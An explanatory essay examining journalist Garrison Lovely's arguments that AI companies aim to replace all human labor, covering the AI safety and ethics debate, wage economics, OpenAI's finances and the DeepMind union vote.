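# Garrison Lovely on AI, human labor and economic obsolescence

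## Lovely's politics and his case that the left should take AI seriously

Garrison Lovely is an American journalist who writes about the economics and politics of artificial intelligence from the socialist left. His central claim is that the leading AI companies want to build machines that can do all human work, and that their success would leave most people with little economic or political power. He made an early version of this argument in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. He developed it in the newsletter Obsolete and then in his first book, *Obsolete* (2026), which calls on the public to stop the companies from building such machines.

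Most modern AI rests on deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Several companies hope to use it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or beats people at almost any intellectual task. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in more economic terms in its charter, as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers or users intend, and of choosing good things to intend. Researchers who fear that alignment will fail speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

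In the socialist tradition, capital means the people who live from owning firms and machines, and labor means the people who live from selling their work. Owners usually have more power, but workers have some leverage because they can withhold work that owners need. Much of Lovely's writing on AI is about what happens if owners stop needing that work.

### From McKinsey to *Obsolete*

Lovely moved to the left while working as a management consultant at McKinsey. He told the story to Spencer Greenberg in *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. McKinsey had sent him to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, to help reorganize its human resources. Then Donald Trump became president, and the project turned to hiring deportation officers. When Lovely and others objected, a senior partner replied that the firm did execution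 and left policy to its clients. Lovely asked what would have stopped McKinsey from helping the Nazis procure barbed wire for their camps. The partner said something about a values-based organization. Lovely later wrote about the firm's work for ICE and for Rikers Island, New York's jail complex, in The Nation. The experience seems to have influenced his writing on AI companies, where he puts little weight on the good intentions of the people in charge.

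Around the same time, in 2017, Lovely found effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and cost-effectiveness to decide how to do the most good. He disclosed in the Jacobin essay that he began giving 10 to 20 percent of his income to global health and anti-factory-farming groups, volunteered as a local organizer and worked at a related poverty nonprofit. He was wary of the part of the movement focused on AI because the problem looked so uncertain and so much avoidable suffering already existed.

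Socialists and effective altruists do not usually get along, but Lovely told Clearer Thinking that both are radically egalitarian, since both refuse to value a stranger overseas less than a neighbor. Effective altruists respond to the fact that about $5,000 can save a life by asking people to donate more, while socialists ask why anyone has billions. Lovely thinks effective altruism (EA) is good at the first but barely does the second, and he admits that its dependence on billionaire donors repels the left. He also argued in Jacobin that longtermism, the view popular in EA that people should give great weight to the far future, is compatible with socialism. His own socialism is fairly cautious. He likes markets for setting prices, favors public health insurance and worker seats on company boards, and distrusts attempts to change everything at once.

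Some of Lovely's funding has come from people who worry about AI risk. EA Funds once gave him a grant for work at New York Focus, a nonprofit newsroom covering state politics. EA Funds receives money from Open Philanthropy, which Lovely described as the leading funder of AI safety organizations, including many mentioned in his essay. A grant from JueYan Zhang through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund helps pay for the newsletter, over which Lovely says he keeps complete editorial independence. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, also made him a Reporter in Residence. This funding doesn't refute his arguments, but it means he has ties to one side when he judges disputes between AI safety people and their critics.

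The book took nearly three years. OR Books, which published it with The Nation, first planned *Obsolete* for October 2025 with the subtitle *Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence*. By the time of Lovely's preorder notice, *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (2026), the book had a new subtitle, about a "Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace You" and ways of stopping it, and a wide release date of June 23. The book came out in the United States on September 29, 2026, with "Us" in place of "You". The new subtitle describes the argument better because it mentions replacement instead of superintelligence.

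### Three camps

Lovely had followed AI since college but held off writing about it because he had no technical background. He told Nathan J. Robinson in Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* that he changed his mind after reading the coverage that followed ChatGPT, much of which either repeated company press releases or dismissed the technology out of hand. In his 2024 essay, he tries to improve on that coverage by sorting the debate into three camps.

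AI ethics researchers study the harm that existing systems do. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, documented algorithmic bias in their 2018 "Gender Shades" paper. People in this camp told Lovely that they expect more discrimination in lending and sentencing, more surveillance at work and a richer tech elite, rather than extinction or complete technological unemployment.

The AI safety camp fears that people will lose control of AI systems far more capable than today's. Its best-known members are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Many of its members come from effective altruism, though the worry is older than that movement.

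Boosters want AI developed faster. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agrees with the safety camp that AGI is possible but expects it to bring abundance, and has written that people will die if AI is slowed down. A few boosters would even accept machines as humanity's successors. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* opens with two of them, the Google cofounder Larry Page and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has said that "we should not resist succession."

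Ethics and safety people are mostly not allies, although both want to restrain the companies. Lovely gave Clearer Thinking several reasons, including a clash of personalities and backgrounds, but the most important is a disagreement about facts. A machine has to be extremely capable to threaten everyone. Ethics researchers work on showing how AI systems fail, so the safety camp's warnings sound to them like advertising for the companies.

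The book keeps the same camps but renames them. In his Jacobin review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Christopher Webb reports that Lovely now speaks of worriers, critics and accelerationists, and adds a fourth position for himself, the AI reformer. A reformer thinks deep learning is powerful but that the wrong people are directing it toward the wrong ends. Any such grouping is rough, and Webb repeats Lovely's observation that Elon Musk has sided with the Service Employees International Union against Nancy Pelosi and Andreessen. McQue's guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), also describes a range of competing ideologies. Others do not always share Lovely's view of his own position. An essay from the Hoover Institution portrays him as a prophet at one pole of a misleading contest between humans and machines.

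### The complaint against the left

Lovely complained that when socialists wrote about AI in 2023, they wrote about discrimination, or about automation in a world of weak unions and powerful owners. He said the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone.

Lovely attributes the left's neglect of AI partly to culture. He told Clearer Thinking that the people who care most about technology are rarely leftists and often dislike the left, so leftists tend to see anyone worried about AI as a political enemy. Other leftists doubt that AGI is possible, or at least that it is near. Lovely still finds the neglect odd, because the stated goal of these unelected capitalists is a system that would make an excellent replacement for workers, and socialists already have a theory about such capitalists.

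Lovely uses the theory to join the two halves of his politics. Socialists already believe that firms pursue profit and leave other people to bear the harm, and AI safety researchers believe that careless development could be catastrophic. Together, these beliefs imply that AI firms have a reason to ignore the risk of catastrophe. More capable and independent systems earn more money, while safety work takes staff and computing time away from the product. Someone who accepts this reasoning about oil companies needs no new political principle to accept it about AI companies. They do need to be convinced that the technology is dangerous enough, which socialist theory can't establish.

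For readers who remain unconvinced, Lovely adds that legislators will listen to technologists if only technologists are willing to say that AI is improving fast. By refusing to discuss future systems, he writes, socialists are "ceding their seat at the table". Somebody will also decide what values a powerful AI system serves. The philosopher David Chalmers told him that this question eventually brings back all the questions of political philosophy, and Chalmers was unsure that tech companies should answer them. This argument is better for a skeptical reader because it works even if the chance of extinction is tiny. Lovely has weaker support for his claim that the doubters do not speak for the typical democratic socialist. The polls in his essay show large majorities in the United States and Britain against building human-level AI, but they surveyed the general public.

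The complaint is now out of date. In 2026 the left-wing magazine Current Affairs published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, which argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is among them. Jacobin has also published more of Lovely's work, including *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), on AI and labor discipline.

### Distraction and hype

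Many AI ethics researchers think the left was right to stay away. Several told Lovely that talk of extinction exaggerates what the companies' products can do and draws attention from people whom AI is hurting now. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, suspected that the narratives about existential risk were "a play to take all the air out of the room" and prevent meaningful action in the present. Deborah Raji, who studies flawed and discriminatory AI models, suggested that if the tech giants have to be the villain, they would rather be an abstract one in the distant future. Raji also complained that the safety side has more money and power. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) makes a similar charge against a tech elite that amplifies doomsaying, and says some of its members take their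 ideas from effective altruism and longtermism.

These are separate accusations. One is about attention, the other about motive.

Lovely responds to the worry that long-term AI risks distract from present harms by arguing that AI can cause harm today and still threaten everyone later. He points to Sam Bowman, an AI professor who has researched algorithmic bias and also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Safety advocates often draw a comparison with climate policy, where few people think work on long-term warming dangerously distracts from air pollution. People focused on present harms and people focused on extinction risk have both called for legal protection for whistleblowers and for making companies liable for the harm their models do.

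These points are true but don't fully answer the objection, because two consistent beliefs can still compete for the same money and the same senators' time. Lovely largely concedes this. He told Clearer Thinking that someone who sees even a one percent chance of AI ending the world in the next fifty years has a strong case for putting that problem ahead of every other problem with AI. Safety people do put it first in practice, so the crowding out that ethics researchers complain about is a predictable result of taking the safety view seriously.

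His own essay also contains a good example for the other side, in which worry about the future produced a policy that left existing products alone. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to share safety test results only for models that were probably larger than any they had trained. Myers West called thresholds of this kind a "massive carveout". Markus Anderljung, of the AI safety think tank GovAI, told Lovely that he wanted some rules for current models too, but that rules for systems nobody has built yet are much easier to pass. This is one case, and it does not show that stricter rules would have passed otherwise.

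Lovely's best answer on attention is that AI safety and AI ethics are both poorly funded next to the industry, and each would gain more from weakening the industry than from defeating the other. Companies put more than $600 billion into AI between 2020 and 2022. One estimate put AI safety funding in 2022 at $144 million, and he could find no comparable figure for ethics. Lovely also argues in the book, as Webb quotes him, that present harms and possible catastrophes are "symptoms of the same underlying dynamics", such as competitive pressure and concentrated power. If so, a measure that makes companies answerable should help with both. This argument works well for liability law but less well for research budgets, because researchers who study biased lending models have less time for alignment.

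Lovely questions whether Big Tech wants to spread the story that AI could cause human extinction, since its chiefs did not sign a May 2023 statement that put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nearly seven hundred people signed the one-sentence statement, most of them academics. The only signatory who ran a publicly traded company was Dustin Moskovitz, who headed the software firm Asana and finances Open Philanthropy. No Meta executives signed, nor did anyone from Amazon, Apple or IBM.

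The count refutes the idea that the whole industry was behind the story. But Sam Altman of OpenAI was near the top of the list of signatories, along with the heads of the other leading AI labs, who have the most to gain if investors believe that their products are immensely powerful. So the argument works for Amazon and Apple, which few people suspected, but is weak for OpenAI. It also doesn't rebut Raji's suggestion, which Lovely himself calls far more plausible than a deliberate campaign, because a company can find a distant danger convenient without having invented it.

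Altman's public statements are more useful evidence. In January 2023 he said the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us." Asked a similar question in Senate testimony that May, he did not mention extinction, and by November he was predicting the best world ever. If talk of doom sold products, he would probably have talked about it more as OpenAI approached profitability. But if he changes his forecasts when it suits him, the gloomy one may also have been useful to him at the time. Lovely told Current Affairs that there is "some truth" in the charge that executives use extinction talk to promote products or put off regulation, and that he knew of specific cases.

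The argument flared up again in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts what followed. Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging labs and governments to cooperate in pacing the technology. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, saw this as the old pattern, calling extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Amodei's essay fits that description reasonably well, but Coxon's resignation does not, since companies seldom promote themselves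 through employees who quit and call them reckless.

The technology critic Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, flatly denies that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the idea may help fuel the movement against big tech. Lovely should welcome this conclusion because, if it is right, fear of the distant harm recruits people to fight the near ones, contrary to the distraction charge. It is so far a guess about a few weeks of public alarm.

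Other skeptics don't question anyone's motives. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, sees widespread and multiplying problems from AI development, none involving a machine that kills everyone. A list of signatures or an appeal for unity won't persuade these skeptics. They would first have to be shown that machines can become capable enough to displace people, and the book starts with that question as it applies to work.

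## Machines that would do all human work

Lovely uses the name "the Obsoleting Project" for the AI industry's effort to build machines that can do all human labor. He explains the name in the prologue of *Obsolete*, excerpted in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*. He complains that the term AGI makes people picture a new kind of mind. He would rather they pictured a new kind of machine, "one that doesn't make products or services, but produces labor itself."

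The tractor put many farm workers out of a job, but it could only do farm work, and the workers could move to factories that needed people. Owners have replaced workers with machines for centuries, but they always needed people to do whatever the machines couldn't. People are slow to raise and educate, and they need food and shelter. A machine that could do any job would free owners from needing them, because it could also do whatever new jobs appeared. Lovely expects AI executives to reply that AI will help workers, or that people will find other work, but he thinks the executives' stated goals contradict these replies.

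His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms gain by replacing workers with cheaper machines.
2. The leading AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, which would outperform people at most paid work.
3. These companies have more money behind them than any earlier project, including the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.
4. So people should take seriously the possibility that machines will replace human labor entirely.

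The conclusion is modest because it leaves open whether the project will succeed. The points about profit and AGI show only what companies want. Only the money bears on whether they will get it, and Lovely writes in the preorder notice that the scale of the resources is the best reason to believe the project might work. That is weak evidence without some sign that the technology can do the job. OpenAI also defines AGI in terms of "most" work, while Lovely describes the project in terms of "all" work, a difference that matters a great deal for wages.

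### The perfect worker

Lovely's idea that firms want to be rid of workers dates back to the "Perfect Workers" section of his 2024 essay. He quotes Karl Marx's remark that "the machine is a means for producing surplus-value", meaning the value that workers produce beyond what their employer pays them. Managers from Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers' movements with a stopwatch, to Jeff Bezos of Amazon have resented how people fall short of machines. An obedient AGI would never tire or need a bathroom break. Ajeya Cotra, then an AI risk researcher at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that a maximally efficient market economy would not involve people at all, because "humans are just very inefficient creatures for making money."

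Lovely's argument relies on Marx less than it appears to. Marx thought that only human labor creates surplus value and that machines help owners extract more of it, so a firm with no workers fits his theory badly. Lovely also quotes the *Communist Manifesto* on the worker as "an appendage of the machine", but that phrase describes someone who still has a job. Lovely can make his argument without Marx's theory of value. He needs only the claim that firms will use a cheaper and more obedient substitute for workers when they can get one, which few economists of any politics would deny.

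He gives the claim a longer history in *The Bosses' Oldest Dream*, an article adapted from the book that Jacobin published on October 1, 2026. It begins with Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical forerunners of the computer in nineteenth-century England. Babbage wanted to watch workers closely and divide their work into standard, measurable tasks, as a step toward automating it. Lovely relies here on an essay by the AI scholar Meredith Whittaker, who traces similar methods of control to slave plantations. Babbage praised machinery as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents." Lovely's modern example is Amazon, whose workers accuse it of using software to watch them and stifle union organizing. He says the company also leads in replacing them.

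As current evidence, Lovely cites Yoshua Bengio, who says the chief executives he talks to will automate jobs as fast as they can. He also cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than a thousand large employers, in which over 40 percent planned to cut staff by 2030 because of automation. The survey supports his point about employers' motives, but his article leaves out that the same report projected a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030. Employers can want fewer workers for their current tasks and still hire for others.

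Lovely also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are worth between $140 million and $167 million per employee, while the most valuable companies of recent decades were worth at most about $30 million per employee. These figures mostly reflect what investors expect. They also leave out the people at other companies who make the chips and build the data centers.

### A worker for five dollars a day

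In the 2024 essay, Lovely imagines a future model that can do most of a person's tasks and costs "a few bucks" for a day's work. To illustrate how this could affect wages with invented numbers, suppose a bookkeeper costs a firm $300 a day, and an AI system does the same work equally well for $5. The bookkeeper can offer to work for less, but the firm has no reason to pay more than $5. Retraining doesn't help if AI can do the new job just as cheaply. If firms can get as much AI labor as they like at this price, nobody can earn more than $5 a day for work that AI does equally well. Many goods would become cheaper too, so $5 would buy more than it does now, but rent might not fall much.

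The result is different if chips and electricity are scarce. Suppose drug companies would pay $3,000 for the same day of computing because AI can use it to do research worth that much, and they have enough of this research to use all the computing available. The price of a day's computing then rises to about $3,000, although running the machine still costs only $5. No firm will pay that for bookkeeping, so the bookkeeper keeps the job at $300. Economists call this comparative advantage. AI could do the books just as well, but using it for that would mean giving up research worth ten times as much.

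The bookkeeper is safe only while computing stays scarce. If computing that costs $5 to run sells for $3,000, companies have a strong reason to build more data centers. The added computing goes to the most valuable research projects first, then to less valuable ones. Once the best remaining project is worth $50 a day, a day of computing sells for $50, and the bookkeeper can't charge more than that. Comparative advantage means that people can always do something useful, but the work may not pay enough to live on.

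Lovely expects companies to build more computing capacity. He argues that each digital worker would be so profitable that companies might end up running billions of them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought it likely that solar panels and data centers would cover the entire surface of the earth. Lovely doesn't mention that the profit on each digital worker would fall as their number grew, just as the bookkeeper's wage did. How much scarcity protects people therefore depends on how quickly companies can add chips and power, and on whether they run out of valuable uses for them.

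### Work that people might keep

So far the example has assumed that AI can do the whole job. Several people in the industry doubt this, according to Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. James Manyika of Google says a task is much easier to automate than a job, and Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects the "last mile" of human labor to be hard to automate. If AI does nine tenths of an accountant's work, the accountant can serve many more clients, and the remaining tenth may become more valuable because the job can't be finished without it. A machine that does most of the work, but not all of it, could therefore raise some people's pay.

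The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on workers depends on which tasks the machine takes. If it takes the easy parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. If it takes the expert parts, more people can do what remains, and pay falls. They found both patterns in four decades of American data. Computers took routine work from accounting clerks, whose pay rose while their numbers fell, and the reverse happened to inventory clerks. This is good evidence against the idea that automation must hurt the workers it affects. It is weaker evidence about Lovely's machine, which would take the easy and the expert parts together, because the data come from a period when machines always left some work for people.

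The economist Adam Ozimek (2026) objects that people want a human to do some kinds of work, which would be true even if machines were perfect. Audiences still pay to watch musicians play, though recordings have been excellent for decades. A robot can't take this kind of job by getting better at it, because the customer is partly paying for the person. Such work is unlikely to disappear, so "all human labor" is probably too strong, but it is much less clear whether it could support most of the population. Customers would still need an income, and people who live by entertaining the owners of machines may not have much bargaining power.

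Others think the direction of the technology is a choice. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* that companies put too much effort into automating existing tasks and too little into creating new ones where people would be productive. Chapter 11 of *Obsolete* has the same title without the question mark, and Lovely interviewed Acemoglu for the book, but the preorder notice does not link the chapter to the paper. The paper's argument resembles Lovely's general position that companies are using deep learning for the wrong things. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, however, new tasks protect workers, whereas the machine Lovely describes could do those tasks too.

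### Control instead of replacement

Many writers on the left agree with Lovely about bosses but reject his conclusion about jobs. In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles compares today's warnings with the computer scare of the 1990s and a 2013 Oxford study that estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. Unemployment was high both times, but Teles blames recessions and austerity. Today employment is historically high, and building data centers may be creating more jobs than AI destroys. Teles expects employers to use AI to make work less skilled and therefore cheaper.

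Merchant (2026) similarly argues in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* that AI has so far not replaced tens of millions of workers but is "mostly making them miserable." Even Sam Altman has said that many companies blame AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway.

Doctorow (2026), in *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch*, goes further, describing Taylor as a con artist who sent unqualified young men with stopwatches into factories. Rich industrialists paid him handsomely, Doctorow says, because he promised control over their workers, and AI companies sell the same promise. If he is right, bosses' purchases of AI don't show that it works, which is a problem for an argument that relies so heavily on the money spent on AI. *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* makes the problem worse by stressing how much bosses value control for its own sake.

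Still, Lovely can accept nearly everything these writers say about the present. Dividing a job into simple, measured tasks makes the job worse and can also make it easier to automate later, which was Babbage's plan. They disagree about whether employers will keep needing the people they mistreat. Teles and Merchant have the better account of 2026, but whether they are right about 2036 depends on what machines can do by then. The failure of earlier predictions tells us little about that, because nobody in 1995 or 2013 had a machine that could write its own software.

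### The bubble dispute

Investors may have made a mistake. The blogger Ed Zitron, the loudest proponent of the view that AI is a bubble, argued for years that AI companies lose money even on their paying customers. In late 2025 he said that OpenAI was spending two or three times what it earned just to run its models, not counting the cost of training new ones.

In June 2026 someone leaked OpenAI's audited accounts to Zitron. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026) reported that the company took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss of $38.5 billion included a very large paper loss connected with its conversion into a for-profit company.

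Lovely (2026) replied two days later in *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. Lovely looked at the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of serving customers. OpenAI spent $2.65 billion on serving customers in 2024, against revenue of $3.7 billion, for a margin of 28 percent. In 2025 it spent $7.5 billion and the margin rose to 43 percent. Enough growth can pay for a company's research if it makes money on each customer, but growth speeds up bankruptcy if it loses money on each one. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* had already estimated a margin of about 30 percent on running OpenAI's GPT-5.

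Some readers objected that OpenAI may record part of the cost of serving customers as sales and marketing, on which it spent $5.73 billion in 2025. Even if all of that money went on serving customers, the total cost would be $13.23 billion, almost exactly OpenAI's revenue. So Zitron's claim that running the models costs two or three times revenue is wrong either way. But if all of it did go on serving customers, OpenAI would have almost no margin, and Lovely's confidence that it earns far more from ChatGPT than it costs to serve would be misplaced.

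A better objection is that training is a recurring cost, whereas Lovely treats it as a fixed cost that growth can cover. A model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one, so OpenAI, which spent $19.18 billion on research and development, has to keep spending to stay competitive. Lovely accepts that these costs may never go away and says that revenue must outgrow them. Revenue did so between 2024 and 2025, when the operating loss fell from $2.37 to $1.60 for each dollar of revenue, although the loss itself more than doubled. He also concedes that OpenAI might never become profitable. The company expects to lose $115 billion before it makes a profit, nearly four times as much as Uber, the previous record holder.

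Later, in October, leaked documents showed that OpenAI had cut its 2026 revenue forecast by $20 billion, according to *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink* (Wilkins, 2026). The cut matters because Lovely's defense of the business depends on growth.

Lovely wins the narrow argument with Zitron, but it settles little about human labor. Many internet companies failed after 2000 and the internet survived. An AI crash could likewise ruin investors and delay the Obsoleting Project without ending it. A healthy margin would show only that customers find AI worth paying for, and they might be buying it as a tool for their workers rather than a replacement.

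### How much of a job AI can do

In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil sorts people who write about AI and work into the patient, the alarmed and the excited. He finds that they disagree partly about how fast AI is improving and how much stands in the way of its adoption. Lovely is clearly among the alarmed. In the preorder notice, he imagines deep learning as a child born in 2012, when the method began to work well. At six it could barely put a sentence together, at twelve it wrote passable code, and at fourteen it does "year-long engineering projects in an hour." Lovely asks what jobs will be left for human children born in 2012, who will finish college as the Class of 2034.

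Some measurements do show rapid progress. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". In March 2025 METR found that the time horizon on its mostly software tasks was about an hour and had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in 2031, before the Class of 2034 graduates.

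But half the time is not good enough for most employers, and software is easier to check than much office work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a broader test by Patwardhan and colleagues, in which AI systems could match or outperform up to 47 percent of industry professionals on a fixed set of economically valuable tasks. Someone had already defined those tasks, though, and deciding what needs doing is a large part of many jobs.

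Employers and workers have adopted AI quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46 percent of American respondents were using AI language models at work by mid-2025. But people who use AI at work still have jobs, so the survey is equally consistent with AI helping workers and with AI beginning to replace them.

Evidence from the job market is thinner. Jacobin introduced Lovely's October article with the statistic that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent in just over a year. The figure probably comes from payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and not estimates of what AI caused. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have hurt young programmers. Lovely also cites Dario Amodei's mid-2025 forecast that AI could eliminate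 half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The forecast period runs until 2030, but unemployment has not yet reached that level.

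## Who gains power when labor is no longer needed

In the prologue he published in *Sam Altman Would Hate It* (2026), Lovely calls the Obsoleting Project "an inequality engine" that turns huge sums of capital "into other people's unemployment." He predicts that if machines did most of what people now do for pay, the winners would be AI developers, other owners of capital, bosses, and any nation or person rich enough to buy a place among them. The losers would be people who work for a living.

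Lovely adds that the people who stand to lose helped build the machines. AI companies train their models on the work of millions of people, which he describes as a "shared inheritance plundered to create private fortunes." This complaint about fairness is separate from his prediction about jobs, since a company that paid for all its training data could still put writers out of work. If the complaint is right, the public has a claim to some of the profits, which is at least as good a reason to share the gains as to stop the project.

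### More output, lower wages

In an August 2026 episode of the Complex Systems podcast, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, Lovely said that if owners can substitute capital for labor, "output goes to the moon and wages crater." He added that it wouldn't be quite that simple, but an invented example shows how output could soar while wages collapse.

A company employs 100 people at $200 a day each and sells $30,000 worth of goods a day. Wages take $20,000 and the owners keep $10,000. The company then buys machines that replace 90 of the workers and double output to $60,000. The machines cost $6,000 a day to run. The ten remaining workers are now more valuable, so the owners double their pay to $400.

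| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Total wages | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of machines | $0 | $6,000 |
| Left for owners | $10,000 | $50,000 |

In Lovely's scenario, machines replace 90 of 100 workers. Output doubles, and so does the average wage of the 10 who still have jobs, but total wages fall by four fifths. The other 90 can't find work elsewhere, because machines do that work too. His October article for Jacobin compares the result to a worldwide game of musical chairs, in which people's economic position depends on the wealth they happened to have when their work stopped being worth paying for, and nobody can work their way up afterwards.

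In his 2024 essay, Lovely also expected AI to be a winner-takes-all business, as software has been. A program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so the leading company can serve the whole market. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, gained nearly $1 trillion in value in the year after ChatGPT came out. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has argued that capitalism built on economies of scale is inherently anti-democratic, and that AI is also anti-democratic because it needs so much capital.

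Lovely's strongest support comes from Sam Altman. In a 2021 essay, Altman predicted that AI would push the cost of intelligence toward zero and that "even more power will shift from labor to capital." He wrote that most people would end up worse off if public policy didn't adapt, and he proposed taxing companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult. Altman and Lovely therefore agree about where AI leads if governments do nothing, but disagree about whether a tax would be enough.

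Competition could prove the winner-takes-all prediction wrong. If several companies sell equally good AI, they will undercut each other, and businesses that use it will do the same. In the example, rivals with the same machines would cut their prices until most of the $50,000 went to customers. But competition also lowers wages further by making AI labor cheaper, as it did for the bookkeeper. Low prices don't help much if you have no income, so Lovely's argument about wages holds even if no single AI company wins.

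### What a payment can't replace

Lovely often discusses lost income and lost power together. It is better to separate three losses: income, leverage at work and political influence.

Income is the easiest to repair. The 90 workers in the example used to earn $18,000 a day together. If the government took that amount from the owners and paid the workers their old wages, the owners would still have $32,000, more than three times what they started with. Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the entire workforce, has made this sort of promise. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) reports his view that AI will create "radical abundance", which governments could share with laid-off workers through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

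The payment doesn't restore the leverage the 90 had as workers. They could once have halted most of the company's production by staying home, but now their absence doesn't affect it. Automation can also weaken workers who keep their jobs. Babbage's contemporaries used machines to replace strikers, and Seema Patel, who teaches law at Stanford, told the Guardian that AI lets Amazon discipline hundreds of thousands of workers in a way no group of human managers could.

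Political influence is harder to judge, because people without jobs would still have votes. But governments also need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders, and officials can refuse. Lovely's most concrete example is surveillance. He told Complex Systems that retired American intelligence officials had said they couldn't review even one percent of what their agencies collected, because they had too few people. A government could now have a language model read everything and rank the people most likely to be conspiring against it. The host, Patrick McKenzie, added that US banks and other firms file about 4 million suspicious activity reports a year with the Treasury's financial crimes network, and that almost nobody reads them. A machine could read them all. A basic income does nothing about this, and it could make dissent riskier if the government can cut off the payments.

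Retired people can't strike, yet politicians treat them carefully because so many of them vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whose work nobody needs, at least while most other people still work and the government depends on them. Nobody knows whether elections would be enough if almost everyone were in the retirees' position. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, told Lovely in 2024 that if people like the outcome of an economy that doesn't need them, it will be because they "started off with the power" and shaped the system to suit human values. On this view, people have to secure their position before they lose their leverage.

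### The DeepMind union

The ten workers who kept their jobs in the example have more leverage than before, until machines can replace them too. Lovely thinks AI researchers are in this position. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026), he wrote about a vote by UK employees of the AI lab Google DeepMind to join a union, which he called a first for a frontier AI company.

According to a Guardian report that Lovely quotes, the workers wanted Google to rule out building technology meant mainly to hurt people, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They were not asking for more money. Some were worried about a deal, since completed, that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI in classified work for "any lawful use". Others felt complicit in Israel's war in Gaza because Google had supplied the Israeli military with AI tools.

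The workers said they would consider protests and "research strikes" if Google refused. In a research strike, staff would stop work likely to improve important products such as Gemini, Google's chatbot, but would keep making minor updates so that managers wouldn't notice. This would make next year's model worse rather than stop today's production, as an ordinary strike does. It could work because managers find it hard to tell a researcher who isn't trying from one with a difficult problem. But a strike that nobody notices puts no pressure on Google, so the workers would have to make the threat publicly even if they carried it out in secret.

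Google employees had reason to look for something stronger than a petition. After employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google declined to renew it in 2019. But in 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. More than 600 employees later signed a letter asking the chief executive to refuse classified work, but Google went ahead with it.

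Lovely argues that AI researchers should use their leverage soon. Companies now need them so badly that some researchers can command billion-dollar pay packages. But the companies are trying to build AI that can do AI research, and if they succeed, they will be able to replace their most expensive workers with chips. "Your leverage goes away first, then ours," he tells the researchers. In May he expected this to happen later than the end of 2026, the date some people in the industry were discussing.

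The order in which workers would lose leverage is doubtful, because a translator or a junior programmer has less to begin with and could lose it before a leading AI researcher does. Lovely is more convincing about the researchers, who are unusually hard to replace today and are working to make themselves easier to replace.

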